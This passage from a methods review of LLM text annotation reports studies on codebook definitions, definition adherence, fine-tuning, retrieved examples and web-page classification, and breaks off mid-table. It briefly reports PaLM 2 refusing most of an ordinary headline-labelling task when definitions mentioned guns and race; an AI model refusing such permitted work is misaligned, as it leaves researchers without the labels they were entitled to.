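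The researchers first measured compliance, the share of replies from which a script could extract a valid answer. They then calculated accuracy from those replies alone. The effect of definitions was largest for headlines, which the models had to sort into nine frames such as gun rights and public opinion:

| Model | Valid replies, no definitions | Valid replies, definitions | Accuracy, no definitions | Accuracy, definitions |
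|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 90% | 99% | 53% | 68% |
| PaLM 2 | 40% | 0.7% | 62% | 76% |
| Falcon 7B | 65% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

With the fuller definition, the share of all headlines that PaLM 2 labeled correctly fell from about 25% to under 1%, while ChatGPT's share rose from about 48% to 67%. PaLM 2's accuracy appears to have improved to 76% only because that figure counts just its valid replies, roughly 76 out of more than 10,000.

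Atreja and colleagues suggest that several definitions at once made the instructions harder to follow. Definitions that spelled out frames about guns and race may also have triggered more refusals from PaLM 2, which often refused the headline task outright. Definitions reduced both models' compliance on rumours too, but by much less.

On toxic comments, which had only two labels, nearly every reply from ChatGPT and PaLM 2 was valid with or without a definition. Adding a definition raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 69% to 73% but lowered PaLM 2's from 83% to 81% and Falcon's from 31% to 24%. Definitions of toxicity vary, and PaLM 2 may already have applied one close to that behind the reference labels.

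The concise prompts tested the effect of wording, because they were meant to give the same information as the full prompts in about half as many words. They lowered all three models' accuracy on toxicity and raised it on sentiment. On headlines, ChatGPT's accuracy fell by about five points and Falcon's rose by about nine. These results don't show that either short or long sentences work better in general.

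Asking ChatGPT to explain its labels had a more troubling effect. The share of film reviews it labelled neutral rose from 20% to 54%, while crowd workers had labelled 18% neutral. A researcher could ask for explanations to make the labels easier to check, and get a very different distribution of labels as a result.

The published version, *What's in a Prompt?* (2025), added GPT-4o and again found that accuracy and compliance depended on the prompt. All four models are now out of date, and PaLM 2's near-total refusal in particular is weak evidence of how current models behave. Counting invalid replies is still worthwhile, though, and takes little effort.

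### Shorter codebooks with higher scores

Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, found that labels tended to be more accurate for categories with shorter codebook entries. They used GPT-4o mini to apply 20 categories from education, law, sociology and medicine, one category at a time. F1 averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. Features with longer descriptions also had slightly lower scores in the ethnographic study.

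Both studies compared definitions of different categories, not shorter and longer definitions of the same one. Difficult categories usually need longer definitions, so the link between length and lower scores may reflect difficulty. For example, a codebook can define weather in a line but needs a paragraph to separate economic news from labour, technology and environment. Kim and Mitchell raise this objection and tried to account for complexity by measuring specialised vocabulary and words with several meanings. The association with length remained, but these measures would miss overlap between categories. With 20 categories, there are also at most 20 different lengths to compare.

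Their explanation, that models lose track of relevant information in long prompts, is plausible for a small model like GPT-4o mini. It is also consistent with the voting game, where the smaller models did best with little background. But it does not fit GPT 5.4, which was no less accurate when the researchers padded its codebook with irrelevant text. The correlation is therefore a fair reason to cut background from a small model's prompt, but a poor reason to cut rules from a codebook.

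### Combinations of model, prompt and task

A prompt that works for one model may fail with another. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) compared six open models on four political tasks, using the same definitions throughout. They varied whether the prompt included examples, told the model to act as an expert political scientist, or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

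A different model scored highest on each task. Adding examples raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered it by about 0.04 for GPT-OSS and about 0.03 for Qwen 3, the two models that scored highest without examples. On sentences about how near or distant the effects of climate change seem, Llama 3.1's F1 was 0.57 with the plain prompt, 0.64 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.23 with the expert role.

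Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one choice depends on another. If examples help one model by 0.05 and harm another by 0.04, the average effect is close to zero and describes neither model. McLaren and colleagues conclude that interactions outweigh the average effect of any single choice, and they recommend testing each combination of choices on human-labelled texts from the project itself.

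Some of these swings are probably exaggerated. The climate task had three steps, and only sentences that passed one step went on to the next. Of its 1,037 sentences, about 112 reached the second step and about 45 the third, so a few labels could change the score a lot. The models also ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, which adds random variation. Even so, a fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is hard to explain by chance alone.

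Every model in this comparison already had a fuller definition, so the interactions do not contradict the benefits of having one. An expert role adds no information about where a category ends. Examples can add some, but they add less when the definitions already cover the same cases. In the voting game, GPT 5.4 gained 37 points from examples with the one-line prompt and under 3 with the full codebook.

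### How the choice of texts affects the comparison

The measured benefit of a fuller codebook also depends on which texts are labeled and which metric is used. In the PLOVER study, macro F1 on all 1,033 passages was 0.059 higher with the enriched codebook than with the compact one. On the 312 passages used for the reordering test, accuracy was only 0.7 points higher. The added rules may have helped mainly with rare events, which count more in macro F1 than in accuracy, or the smaller set may have contained fewer difficult cases.

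Adding step-by-step reasoning to the enriched codebook cut macro F1 from 0.633 to 0.477 on the full set, but on the smaller set the same prompt had the highest accuracy of all, 64.2%. He and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Leaving out disputed texts can hide the value of a detailed rule. Çelebi and Penczynski scored only messages that both human annotators had labelled the same way. For promises, the annotators' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements, so borderline messages must have been common. Detailed rules exist largely for such messages, so the one-point gain from the full promise definitions may understate how much they would help with an unfiltered collection.

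### Finding the rule that is missing

A researcher with a weak codebook needs to know which detail to add. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit that starts from the model's errors. The researcher has the model label a development set, finds the categories it confuses most and reads five to ten of the affected texts for each major confusion. The remedy depends on the cause:

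- If the written rule clearly supports the reference label, the model made an error, and the codebook stays as it is.
- If the rule supports the model's label, or similar texts have different reference labels, the reference labels need checking.
- If the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, the researcher rewrites it, provided the same problem recurs in most of the texts read.
- If settling the case would require a new decision about what the concept means, the researcher records it and does not treat it as a wording problem.

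Tai and Li tested Llama 3.3 70B on the codebook for political violence in Pakistan. The catch-all category "other" had the lowest F1, 0.40. The model also found only 46% of government attacks on civilians, although 85% of the reports it labeled as such attacks were correctly labeled. They also audited a second codebook, which sorts politicians' statements about European summits by whether they claim credit, share it, shift blame or just describe the outcome. Its original coders had reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43, so it evidently left out much of what the original coders knew.

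In both cases, rewriting aimed at particular errors reduced those errors on texts not used in the revision. Only some of the repairs also helped a second model, Gemma. A repair that helps several models probably fills a real gap in the rules, but if it helps only one, it may just suit that model's tendencies. The emphasis on boundaries fits the 64-prompt experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, in which explicit rules helped more than a definition.

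Repairing one category can damage another. In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (Kim, Islamaj and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o marked disease names in medical abstracts and sorted them into four categories. The researchers gave it a simple prompt, then the guidelines written for human annotators, then versions that a model or a human expert had revised after studying its errors. An answer counted only if it marked exactly the right words and chose the right category:

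| F1 | Simple prompt | Human guidelines | Revised by a model | Revised by an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Specific disease | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Disease name modifying a noun | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| Class of diseases | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Several diseases in one phrase | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The overall score rose at every step, mostly because labels improved for specific diseases and, in the last step, for modifiers. Labels for phrases naming several diseases got much worse after the revisions. The published recall figures suggest there were probably only about 20 such phrases, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But someone studying these phrases would have done better with the original guidelines, despite their lower overall score.

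Revising a codebook without reference labels is even riskier. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 20 people rewrote their prompts over four or more rounds with nothing to check the results against. Only nine improved their accuracy.

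## Whether the model follows the definition or the category's name

A codebook gives a model a category's name, its definition and sometimes labelled examples. These usually lead to the same label. For example, a report of a political crowd setting fire to a police post fits both the everyday meaning of "violent political demonstration" and the Pakistani codebook's definition, so a correct label does not show which one the model used.

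A model's labels show whether it follows the definition or the category's name only on texts where the two lead to different labels, and most collections contain few such texts. Suppose 1,000 news reports include 300 about street protests and 60 about strikes, and the codebook defines "protest" to exclude strikes. A model that uses the everyday meaning of the word might label the strikes as protests and get everything else right. Its accuracy would be 94%, but it would count 360 protests instead of 300.

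Definition adherence is the extent to which a model's labels follow the supplied definition rather than the usual meaning of the category's name. To measure it, researchers have to use categories whose definitions differ from that usual meaning.

### Moving the definitions to other names

Mishra and colleagues did this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by giving every definition in a codebook to a different category name. With a toy codebook of three categories, the change might look like this:

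| Name | Usual definition | Definition in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| PROTEST | People gather peacefully to make a demand. | Workers refuse to work. |
| RIOT | A crowd turns violent. | People gather peacefully to make a demand. |
| STRIKE | Workers refuse to work. | A crowd turns violent. |

Take a report that a crowd smashed shop windows, which a human annotator labelled RIOT. In the audit, the definition that fits this report belongs to STRIKE. The model receives the rearranged codebook and the report, and its answer falls into one of four groups:

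- STRIKE follows the moved definition.
- RIOT keeps the original mapping between texts and names.
- PROTEST matches neither.
- Anything else, such as VANDALISM, is invalid.

No category name keeps its own definition, so no answer can match both the new pairing of names and definitions and the original one. The clarifications and examples in a codebook entry move with its definition.

Mishra and colleagues applied ten such rearrangements to 1,000 texts from each of three collections: news reports of American protests, short reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The table gives the average results for Mistral-7B. The last column gives the share of answers that would match the moved definition if the model picked names at random.

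| | Names | Moved definition | Original mapping | Neither | Invalid | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

Mistral-7B followed the moved definitions at rates close to random guessing. It kept the original mapping more often in all three collections, especially for the American protests, whose categories have familiar names such as "rally" and "march".

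The 55.80% is less impressive than it looks because one category dominates the protest reports. Halterman and Keith give a baseline score for the same collection, which implies that always answering with the most common category name would match about 65% of the original labels.

The moved definitions evidently changed Mistral-7B's answers without leading it to the right names. On the Pakistani reports, its weighted F1 was about 0.44 when it received only the category names. If it had ignored the definitions in the audit, it should have kept the original mapping at roughly that rate, but it did so on only 21% of the reports.

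Llama 3.3 70B did not clearly do better than the much smaller Llama 3 8B. The researchers tested the larger model on 200 texts per collection with one rearrangement, and it followed the moved definition on 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the Pakistani reports and none of the manifesto sentences. Llama 3 8B followed it on 28%, 18% and 7%.

### Earlier tests of codebook use

The audit builds on seven tests that Halterman and Keith proposed in 2024 and published in *Political Analysis* in 2026. Four of these need no reference labels, so a researcher can run them before any hand-labelling:

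- The model should return only names that are in the codebook.
- Given a definition copied word for word from the codebook, it should return the matching name.
- It should correctly label the codebook's own examples.
- Its labels should stay the same when the codebook lists the categories in a different order.

Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B did well on everything except category order, which also affected the models that He and colleagues tested.

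The remaining tests need reference labels. One adds a strange exclusion to a category in the codebook: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant". The researchers also add a remark about supporting elephants to the text, and they test the model with both changes, each change alone, and neither. To pass, the model must reject the category when both changes are present and keep it in the other three cases. The last two tests give the categories neutral names or swap their definitions, as He and colleagues later did.

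Both models did poorly on the elephant test, and their scores fell when the researchers replaced or swapped the names. The models could match a definition to its name, but they often failed to apply the definition to a news report.

Mistral-7B gave a welfare label to a manifesto sentence supporting more money for education, although the codebook's entry for welfare excludes education. It labelled one news report RALLY, a word in the report's first sentence, although the report fitted the definition of DEMONSTRATION. Halterman and Keith take these labels as evidence that the model was matching words in the text to words in the category names.

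In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) tried every pairing of category names and definitions on four tasks. A task with three categories has six pairings, one of them correct. They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for random ones. On natural language inference, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the correct pairing and an average of 0.74 with the five wrong ones. On sorting posts about mental health, it scored 0.35 with the correct pairing and an average of 0.17 with the wrong ones.

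The 0.74 means that GPT-4 mostly followed the moved definitions if the researchers changed the reference labels to fit them, but mostly ignored them if the researchers kept the original labels. Mohammadi and colleagues do not make clear which they did, so their scores are weak evidence for either conclusion. They draw both, writing in one place that models often default to their internal representations and in another that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt.

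### Training on labelled texts

A common remedy for poor labelling is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on correctly labelled texts. When Halterman and Keith fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 21,000 labelled reports from Pakistan, its weighted F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

Mishra and colleagues repeated their audit after fine-tuning two models separately on each collection. The table gives the change in percentage points:

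| | Mistral-7B, moved definition | Mistral-7B, original mapping | Llama 3.1 8B, moved definition | Llama 3.1 8B, original mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | −3.92 | +10.81 | −2.97 | +9.93 |
| Violence in Pakistan | −0.18 | +29.44 | +1.15 | +18.96 |
| Party manifestos | −0.12 | +7.78 | +1.96 | +4.63 |

Agreement with the original mapping rose for all six pairs of model and collection. Definition adherence fell for both models on the protest reports and rose only for Llama on the manifestos. The other three changes in adherence could be due to chance. Scores with the normal codebook improved in all six cases, so a researcher who looked only at those scores might think the models had become better at applying the definitions.

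The training data probably explain this. In the labelled texts, a given kind of event nearly always had the same name, so a model could learn to match the wording of the reports to the names without using the definitions.

A different kind of training does make models use the definitions. Agrawal and Ganapathy (2026), in *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding*, trained models to classify recorded speech by, for example, the caller's banking request or the speaker's emotion. For each training item, they either replaced the category names with random symbols or shuffled the real names among the definitions. This made the names useless as clues, so the model had to rely on the definitions.

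They then tested the models on new tasks in which real names had the wrong definitions. These are the macro F1 scores of one model, Audio Flamingo 3, after each kind of training:

| Training | Correct definitions | Moved definitions | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.165 | 21% |
| Random symbols as names | 0.766 | 0.522 | 68% |
| Shuffled real names | 0.780 | 0.784 | 100% |

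The names had to keep changing during training. When Agrawal and Ganapathy gave each category one fixed symbol throughout, the model did no better on unfamiliar symbols than after ordinary fine-tuning, presumably because it had memorised the symbols. Training with random symbols also lowered the score on the training tasks when the normal names were used, to 0.762, compared with 0.836 after ordinary fine-tuning. Shuffling the real names lowered it much less, to 0.817.

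Following definitions poorly is therefore not inherent to models of this size. However, these were speech tasks with concise definitions, and a long political science codebook may be harder to follow.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

A researcher who has some labelled texts can also put them in the prompt as examples, without changing the model. In retrieval-augmented annotation, a program does this for each new text by finding the labelled texts most similar to it and adding them to the prompt with their labels.

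Giving Mistral-7B similar examples along with the codebook worked well in two of the three collections. Compared with the codebook alone, it raised the weighted F1 from 0.548 to 0.774 on the Pakistani reports and from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos. On the American protest reports, the score rose only from 0.658 to 0.677. Examples chosen at random gave lower scores than similar ones in every comparison.

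To find out why the examples helped, Mishra and colleagues gave each text the most common label among its retrieved examples, without using a language model. This vote scored 0.760 on the Pakistani reports. It achieved more than nine-tenths of the improvement that Mistral-7B got from the examples on those reports, and about three-quarters on the manifestos. Most of the benefit therefore came from the labels of similar texts, which often matched the correct one. On average, 76% of the examples retrieved for a Pakistani report had the same label as the report.

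The language model contributed more when the examples had different labels. On manifesto sentences for which the two leading labels had nearly equal support, Mistral-7B was right 48% of the time and the vote among the examples was right 29% of the time. When all the examples had the same label, the vote was at least as accurate as the model.

The researchers then swapped two labels in the examples without changing the texts. In the Pakistani collection, for instance, every retrieved report of an assassination now had the label for terrorism, and the reverse. The table gives the share of answers that switched from one of the two labels to the other, among texts that had previously received either label:

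| | Mistral-7B, examples only | Mistral-7B, with codebook | Llama 3.3 70B, examples only | Llama 3.3 70B, with codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American protests | 64% | 44% | 69% | 20% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 70% | 65% | 89% | 79% |
| Party manifestos | 45% | 26% | 71% | 9% |

Swapping the labels of the examples changed many answers, even when the prompt also contained the correct codebook. For Llama, the codebook greatly reduced this effect on the manifestos but barely reduced it on the Pakistani reports. One possible reason is that the manifesto swap involved welfare and the environment, which are easy to tell apart, whereas a bombing that kills a politician could be labeled as either assassination or terrorism. The codebook prompts also listed the category names, which the prompts with only examples did not, so the definitions may not account for all of the reduction.

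### Whether moved definitions are a fair test

A codebook that defines a strike as a violent crowd looks like a mistake. A research assistant would probably ask about it or quietly correct it, and a model that answers RIOT may be doing something similar. In a separate test on natural language inference, Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 plainly false definitions, such as one under which a statement "contradicts" another if it must be true whenever the other is. GPT-4 declined to label the texts, which is arguably the best response. A model that keeps the original mapping may therefore still have read the definition. Mishra and colleagues caution that their audit shows which mapping the answers match but not why, and that it does not test whether models can learn a new boundary for a category.

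Neutral names avoid this problem because they don't contradict the definition. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) tested them with artificial customer-support tickets and rules about which tickets to escalate. One rule might be to escalate a ticket if the customer has a certain plan and wants a refund. The rule appeared only in the definition, so the names "escalate" and "hold" could not reveal the answer. These names were appropriate but still interfered with the models' use of the rule. Replacing them with A and B raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 78.9% to 90.9% and Mistral-7B's from 72.3% to 87.7%.

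Llama 3.1 8B got worse with the neutral names, but it was giving the same answer to nearly every ticket. Neutral names also lose information when the ordinary name is a good guide. On more familiar tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, they lowered the accuracy of three small models by 4 to 6 percentage points. (These models return a probability for each option instead of generating text.)

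Strong recent models may be much better at following unusual mappings. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier research in which models the size of GPT-3 could learn reversed labels from examples, while smaller ones could not. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and six other models with reversed rating scales, where 1 rather than 5 meant "excellent". A reversed scale is less odd than a moved definition, since 1 is already the best grade in German schools, for example.

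The researchers converted the reversed scores back to the normal scale and counted how often they matched the normal scores. Models do not perfectly reproduce their own scores, so the researchers also ran the normal scale twice. For ratings of summaries, the results include:

| | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% |
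| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% |

GPT-5.4's small loss could be due to chance, though its agreement fell from 74% to 59% in another test that used a ten-point scale. Reversing five numbers is also easier than keeping track of 12 unrelated moves, so GPT-5.4 might still do badly in the full audit. But GPT-5.4's results show that Mistral-7B is a poor guide to how strong models in 2026 use a codebook.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed a grading criterion in each of 1,000 health conversations, so the model acting as judge should have reversed its verdict. It did so for only 17% of the answers written by one model and 32% of those written by another. However, a reversed medical criterion can look like a mistake, especially if it rewards bad advice.

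### What a model already associates with a category

Definitions from real projects are a more natural test because someone might actually use them. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models look for toxic or hateful posts in five collections, each with its own definition, and then substituted definitions from other projects. Narrow definitions, which require an attack on people for something like race or religion, led the models to flag 7 to 12 percentage points too few posts. A definition from online gaming that covers any disruptive behaviour led them to flag 13 points too many.

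The models evidently responded to the definitions. Their accuracy on comments from Fox News ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on which definition they received. But their stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition, so it could not be used to tell when a definition was wrong for the collection.

Supplying the right definition raised average accuracy only slightly, from 80.3% with the category name alone to 82.0%. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement together corrected 34.8% of the errors models made with the name alone, but only about 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Some answers may have been counted as errors only because the reference labels were wrong, and a better prompt should not make the models reproduce those labels.

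Casanova and colleagues suggest that models do best when a project's definition is close to what they already associate with the category. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each project's definition. Across 54 combinations of model and collection, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.41 after allowing for differences between collections. How well a model had memorised the texts did not predict its accuracy. The similarity may not have caused the higher accuracy, since a stronger model might be better at both explaining and labelling.

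The comparison needs no labelled texts, so choosing between models this way takes little work. It may also show that all of them apply a category differently from how the researcher intended.

### When the difference matters

Whether the model follows the definition or the everyday meaning makes little difference for categories like sport or weather, where the two agree on almost every text. It matters much more when a definition departs from ordinary usage. Halterman and Keith point out that the Crowd Counting Consortium includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while the CAMEO codebook excludes them from "protest". A model that relies on the everyday meaning could return nearly the same labels under both codebooks. A researcher might then conclude that the choice of definition doesn't affect the results, when the model had applied neither definition.

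A random sample is a poor way to detect whether a model follows the definition or the category's name. In the example with strikes, 50 randomly chosen reports would include about three strikes, and even a model that mislabelled all three would look accurate. A researcher would learn far more from 50 reports of strikes, or of other cases where the definition departs from the usual meaning of the name.

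Researchers can also label the same texts twice, changing only the category names. Azizi and colleagues recommend this check because it needs no reference labels. If the model's answers vary between runs, the researcher should also repeat the original prompt, as Kim and colleagues did, to see how many labels change even when the names stay the same. If reference labels are available, Tai and Li suggest comparing each category's F1 under its normal name and under a code such as L001. A higher score with the normal name shows that the model depends on the name, but this is harmless if the name and the definition agree.

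If a category's name and definition do not agree, the simplest remedy is probably a better name. For example, a model is less likely to apply the label "street protest" than "protest" to reports of strikes. When no short name fits the definition, a neutral code is worth trying.

Even a model that follows a codebook perfectly can mislabel texts if the codebook is incomplete. For example, it can count strikes wrongly if the codebook never mentions them. Halterman and Keith argue that a more accurate model would reduce the random variation in the results of a study with such a codebook but leave the bias in place.

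The problem is most serious when a definition changes midway through a project, because the labelled examples and any model fine-tuned on them still reflect the old definition. Mishra and colleagues showed this by moving every definition to a different label while leaving the old labels on the retrieved examples. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 under the new mapping was between 0.02 and 0.03, and it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70 when they relabelled the examples to match. A researcher who decides midway that strikes no longer count as protests therefore has to edit the codebook, relabel the stored examples, and retrain any model that learned from the old labels.

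## Classifying news sites and web pages

Researchers who study what people read online need labels for pages and for the sites that publish them. Often the only text they have is a web address, because the article has moved or is behind a paywall. The model then has to label the page using a few words in the address and whatever it learned about the site in training. Category names can also mislead the model, because the everyday meanings of "political", "governmental" and "reliable" may differ from the researcher's definitions.

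### Four questions about one page

Suppose someone's browsing history contains a football report on the site of a conservative newspaper. A researcher could ask four different questions about it:

| Question | What gets the label | Answer | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of site is this? | The site | News | Usually the homepage |
| Is it political? | The page | No | The article |
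| Which way does it lean? | The outlet | Right | Many articles over time |
| Is it reliable? | The outlet | Unknown | The outlet's accuracy, corrections and ownership |

Knowing a news site's political leaning, its reliability or the topics of its pages does not establish the other two. A conservative newspaper may be reliable or unreliable, and most of its pages may have nothing to do with politics.

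Different parts of a web address can help answer different questions about a site or page. The domain is the site's name, and its ending, such as .de or .gov, may indicate a country or a government. The path, which is everything after the domain, often contains the newspaper section and some words from the headline.

### Political pages, with and without the article

Martinez-Serra, De La Fuente and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Link*, tested how much worse models label web pages when they see only the address instead of the article text. They randomly drew 1,140 visits to news sites from the spring 2022 browsing records of 1,933 people in France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two people labelled each page as political or not, and a third settled their disagreements. GPT-4o and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters labelled the pages from the article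 text and, separately, from the path of the address. The models could answer "skip" if the path was empty or too vague.

Given the article text, all six models matched the human labels more often on political pages than on non-political ones. Gemma 3 27B did best, closely followed by Mistral Small and GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B did worst and labeled far too many pages political. Given only the web address, GPT-4o still separated the two groups well, but most of the other models separated them less well than they had with the text.

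The models labelled slightly fewer pages political from addresses than from articles, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is reassuring for estimating the overall share of political pages, but less so for identifying which people read about politics, because similar totals can hide many pages whose labels changed in each direction. Martinez-Serra and colleagues found that even the better models often gave a page different labels depending on whether they saw its address or its article.

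When only the page's address was available, a list of three or four keywords per country, such as "polit" and "democra" for France, did as well as several of the models on non-political pages. But it can't replace a model, because it did this by labeling almost no pages political.

The models and the human coders may also have used different definitions. The prompt limited the political label to paths "strictly related to politics". The paper gives the coders' rule only for an earlier batch of articles, where they counted as political all hard news (serious reporting on current events) about local, regional, national or international politics. A report on a dispute over hospital funding fits that rule fairly well, but is less clearly "strictly related to politics". The coders disagreed with each other most about the economy, health and education, where the two wordings are also most likely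 to lead to different labels.

The models tended to label nonpolitical pages as political. The mismatch in definitions probably didn't cause these false positives, because the narrower wording given to the models should have made them miss political pages instead. Either the word "strictly" had little effect on the models' labels, or the people were stricter than their rule suggests.

The June 2025 version of the paper treats these false positives as a weakness of some models that adds noise to later analyses. The November revision, *Beyond the Link* (De La Fuente-Cuesta, Martinez-Serra and colleagues, 2025), describes a systematic bias in which the models seem to label centrist news as political too often. This is more serious because it could make readers of centrist outlets look more interested in politics than they are. The revision also makes a more modest claim about web addresses,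 saying that they "embed relevant information", whereas the June version said they held "most of the news content".

All six models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with the articles. A better model helps less with URLs, because some publishers use paths that contain no information about the story.

### Kinds of site

Security and privacy researchers often need a list of sites of one kind, for example to check how government sites track their visitors. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026) tested five recent open models with 20 to 33 billion parameters on three such tasks. The models classified sites first from the address alone and then with a browser tool that let them open the site and read its text. The table gives the range across the five models, with accuracy in the first four rows and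 a measure of overlap between sets of labels in the last.

| Task | Possible labels | Address only | With access to the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governmental or not, all sites | 2 | 92–95% | 95–97% |
| Governmental or not, sites without a government ending | 2 | 88–93% | 93–95% |
| Country, all sites | 10 | 79–84% | 89–96% |
| Country, sites with a general ending such as .com | 10 | 39–53% | 69–91% |
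| Category, such as news or business | 13 | 0.44–0.59 | 0.56–0.71 |

Access to the site helped most where the address held the fewest clues. The .de ending is enough to identify a German site, but a German site ending in .com may look like any other until the model reads its text. The gain measures the effect of allowing the models to visit a site, whether or not they opened the page before answering.

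The scores for government sites are less impressive than they look. Half the sites in that collection are governmental, and 76% of those have a dedicated ending such as .gov, while none of the non-governmental sites does. Checking only the ending would give the right answer about 88% of the time. Among the sites without such an ending, always answering "not governmental" would be right about 81% of the time. The models beat both figures, but not by much when they had only the address.

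The country scores with access may also be too high. To label a site with a general ending, Bozzolan and colleagues required that it appear in only one country's list of popular sites, that its homepage be in that country's main language, and that its server be on the same continent. A model that opens the site can therefore use its language, which helped determine the reference label. Language is a good guide to the country for China, Italy, Japan and Turkey, which are among the nine countries, but it would be less useful for telling a Mexican site from an Argentine one.

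Still, the models did much better than Cloudflare Radar, a free commercial service that reports where requests for a site come from. It returned a country for only half the sites. It was right for 40% of the 2,344 sites where it gave a clear answer and a comparison was possible.

### Categories with incomplete reference labels

A site can belong to several of the 13 categories at once, so Bozzolan and colleagues scored that task by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of labels that the model and the reference share, divided by the number that appear in either. If the only reference label for a sports magazine is "sports" and the model answers "sports" and "news", the score is 1/2, although the model's answer is arguably better.

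The reference labels come from Curlie, a web directory whose volunteer editors tend to enter only some of the categories that fit. Curlie had 836 labels for 807 sites, while crowd workers in an earlier study gave the same sites 2,088. Bozzolan and colleagues used Curlie's subcategories and site descriptions to add missing labels, then reviewed 150 sites by hand. The labels were exactly right for 57% of the sites and correct but incomplete for another 31%.

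These figures imply a rough upper limit on the scores. If an incomplete entry usually has only one of two labels, someone who matched the manual review perfectly would score about 0.8 at best. Muse Glimmer 30B scored 0.71 with access, about 0.09 below that limit. Four of the five models with access also beat Homepage2Vec, an older classifier trained on Curlie that scored 0.60, but none did with only the address.

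### The Louisiana Egg Commission

The government task had a different problem, because existing labels did not fit the definition behind them. One of the collections that Bozzolan and colleagues started from defines a governmental site as one whose domain a national government registers and uses. The collection includes the site of the Louisiana Egg Commission, which belongs to Louisiana's Department of Agriculture and Forestry, so a state government runs the site, not the national government.

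Of 200 randomly chosen sites in the collection, only 138 (69%) met the stated definition. A model that applied the definition perfectly would reject the other 62 and be marked wrong on each, so it would score much lower than a model that ignored the definition and used the everyday meaning of "governmental". A low score on such a collection could therefore mean that a model follows definitions well.

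Bozzolan and colleagues rewrote the definition to fit the collection's apparent purpose. Their version covers any site run by a government body, or by an organisation under substantial government control, if a primary goal is to deliver government services to citizens, including announcements and the exchange of information. It fits 183 of the 200 sites. They judged 16 of the other 17 not to be governmental in any real sense.

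The new definition allows more kinds of site operator but fewer site purposes. Readers could disagree about how to apply it, for example over whether providing facts about eggs is a government service. The 92% fit is somewhat inflated because the researchers tested the new wording on the same 200 sites they had used to find the old wording's faults.

Rewriting the definition was reasonable because the earlier research concerned the privacy and security of sites that citizens use to deal with the state. For a study of national governments, it would have been better to keep the definition and remove the Egg Commission.

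### Looking for a rare kind of site

Bozzolan and colleagues also had two models, GPT-OSS 20B and Muse Glimmer, label the 10,000 most popular websites as pornographic or not. The models agreed on 98.5% of them. Of the sites they disagreed on, 117 were still accessible, and Muse Glimmer was right about 94 of those. GPT-OSS's errors were mostly sites it wrongly labeled pornographic.

The bigger uncertainty concerns the 9,367 sites that neither model flagged. The researchers opened 150 of them and found no pornography. But if 2% of the unflagged sites were pornographic, a sample of 150 would still contain none about one time in 20. That would add 187 pornographic sites to the roughly 520 implied by the rest of the check. Muse Glimmer's recall is probably close to 97%, but on this evidence it could be as low as 72%. Bozzolan and colleagues acknowledge that both models may have missed the same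 sites.

### Which way an outlet leans

An outlet's leaning is harder to identify from a single page. When a model receives only the domain, its label depends more on the information it already has about the outlet than on the words in the prompt.

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, gave GPT-4 the domains of 5,877 news sources and asked it to rate each source on a seven-point scale from far left to far right. GPT-4 had no internet access, and the prompt allowed it to return −1 for unfamiliar sites. The reference ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a service whose reviewers rate each outlet by its positions on issues such as taxes, abortion and immigration.

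The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.89, which is very high. It describes only a third of the sources, however. The paper prints the full 5,877 beside the correlation, but GPT-4 rated just 1,975 of them. How often it abstained depended heavily on popularity:

| Popularity of the site | Sites | No rating from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 1,466 | 32% |
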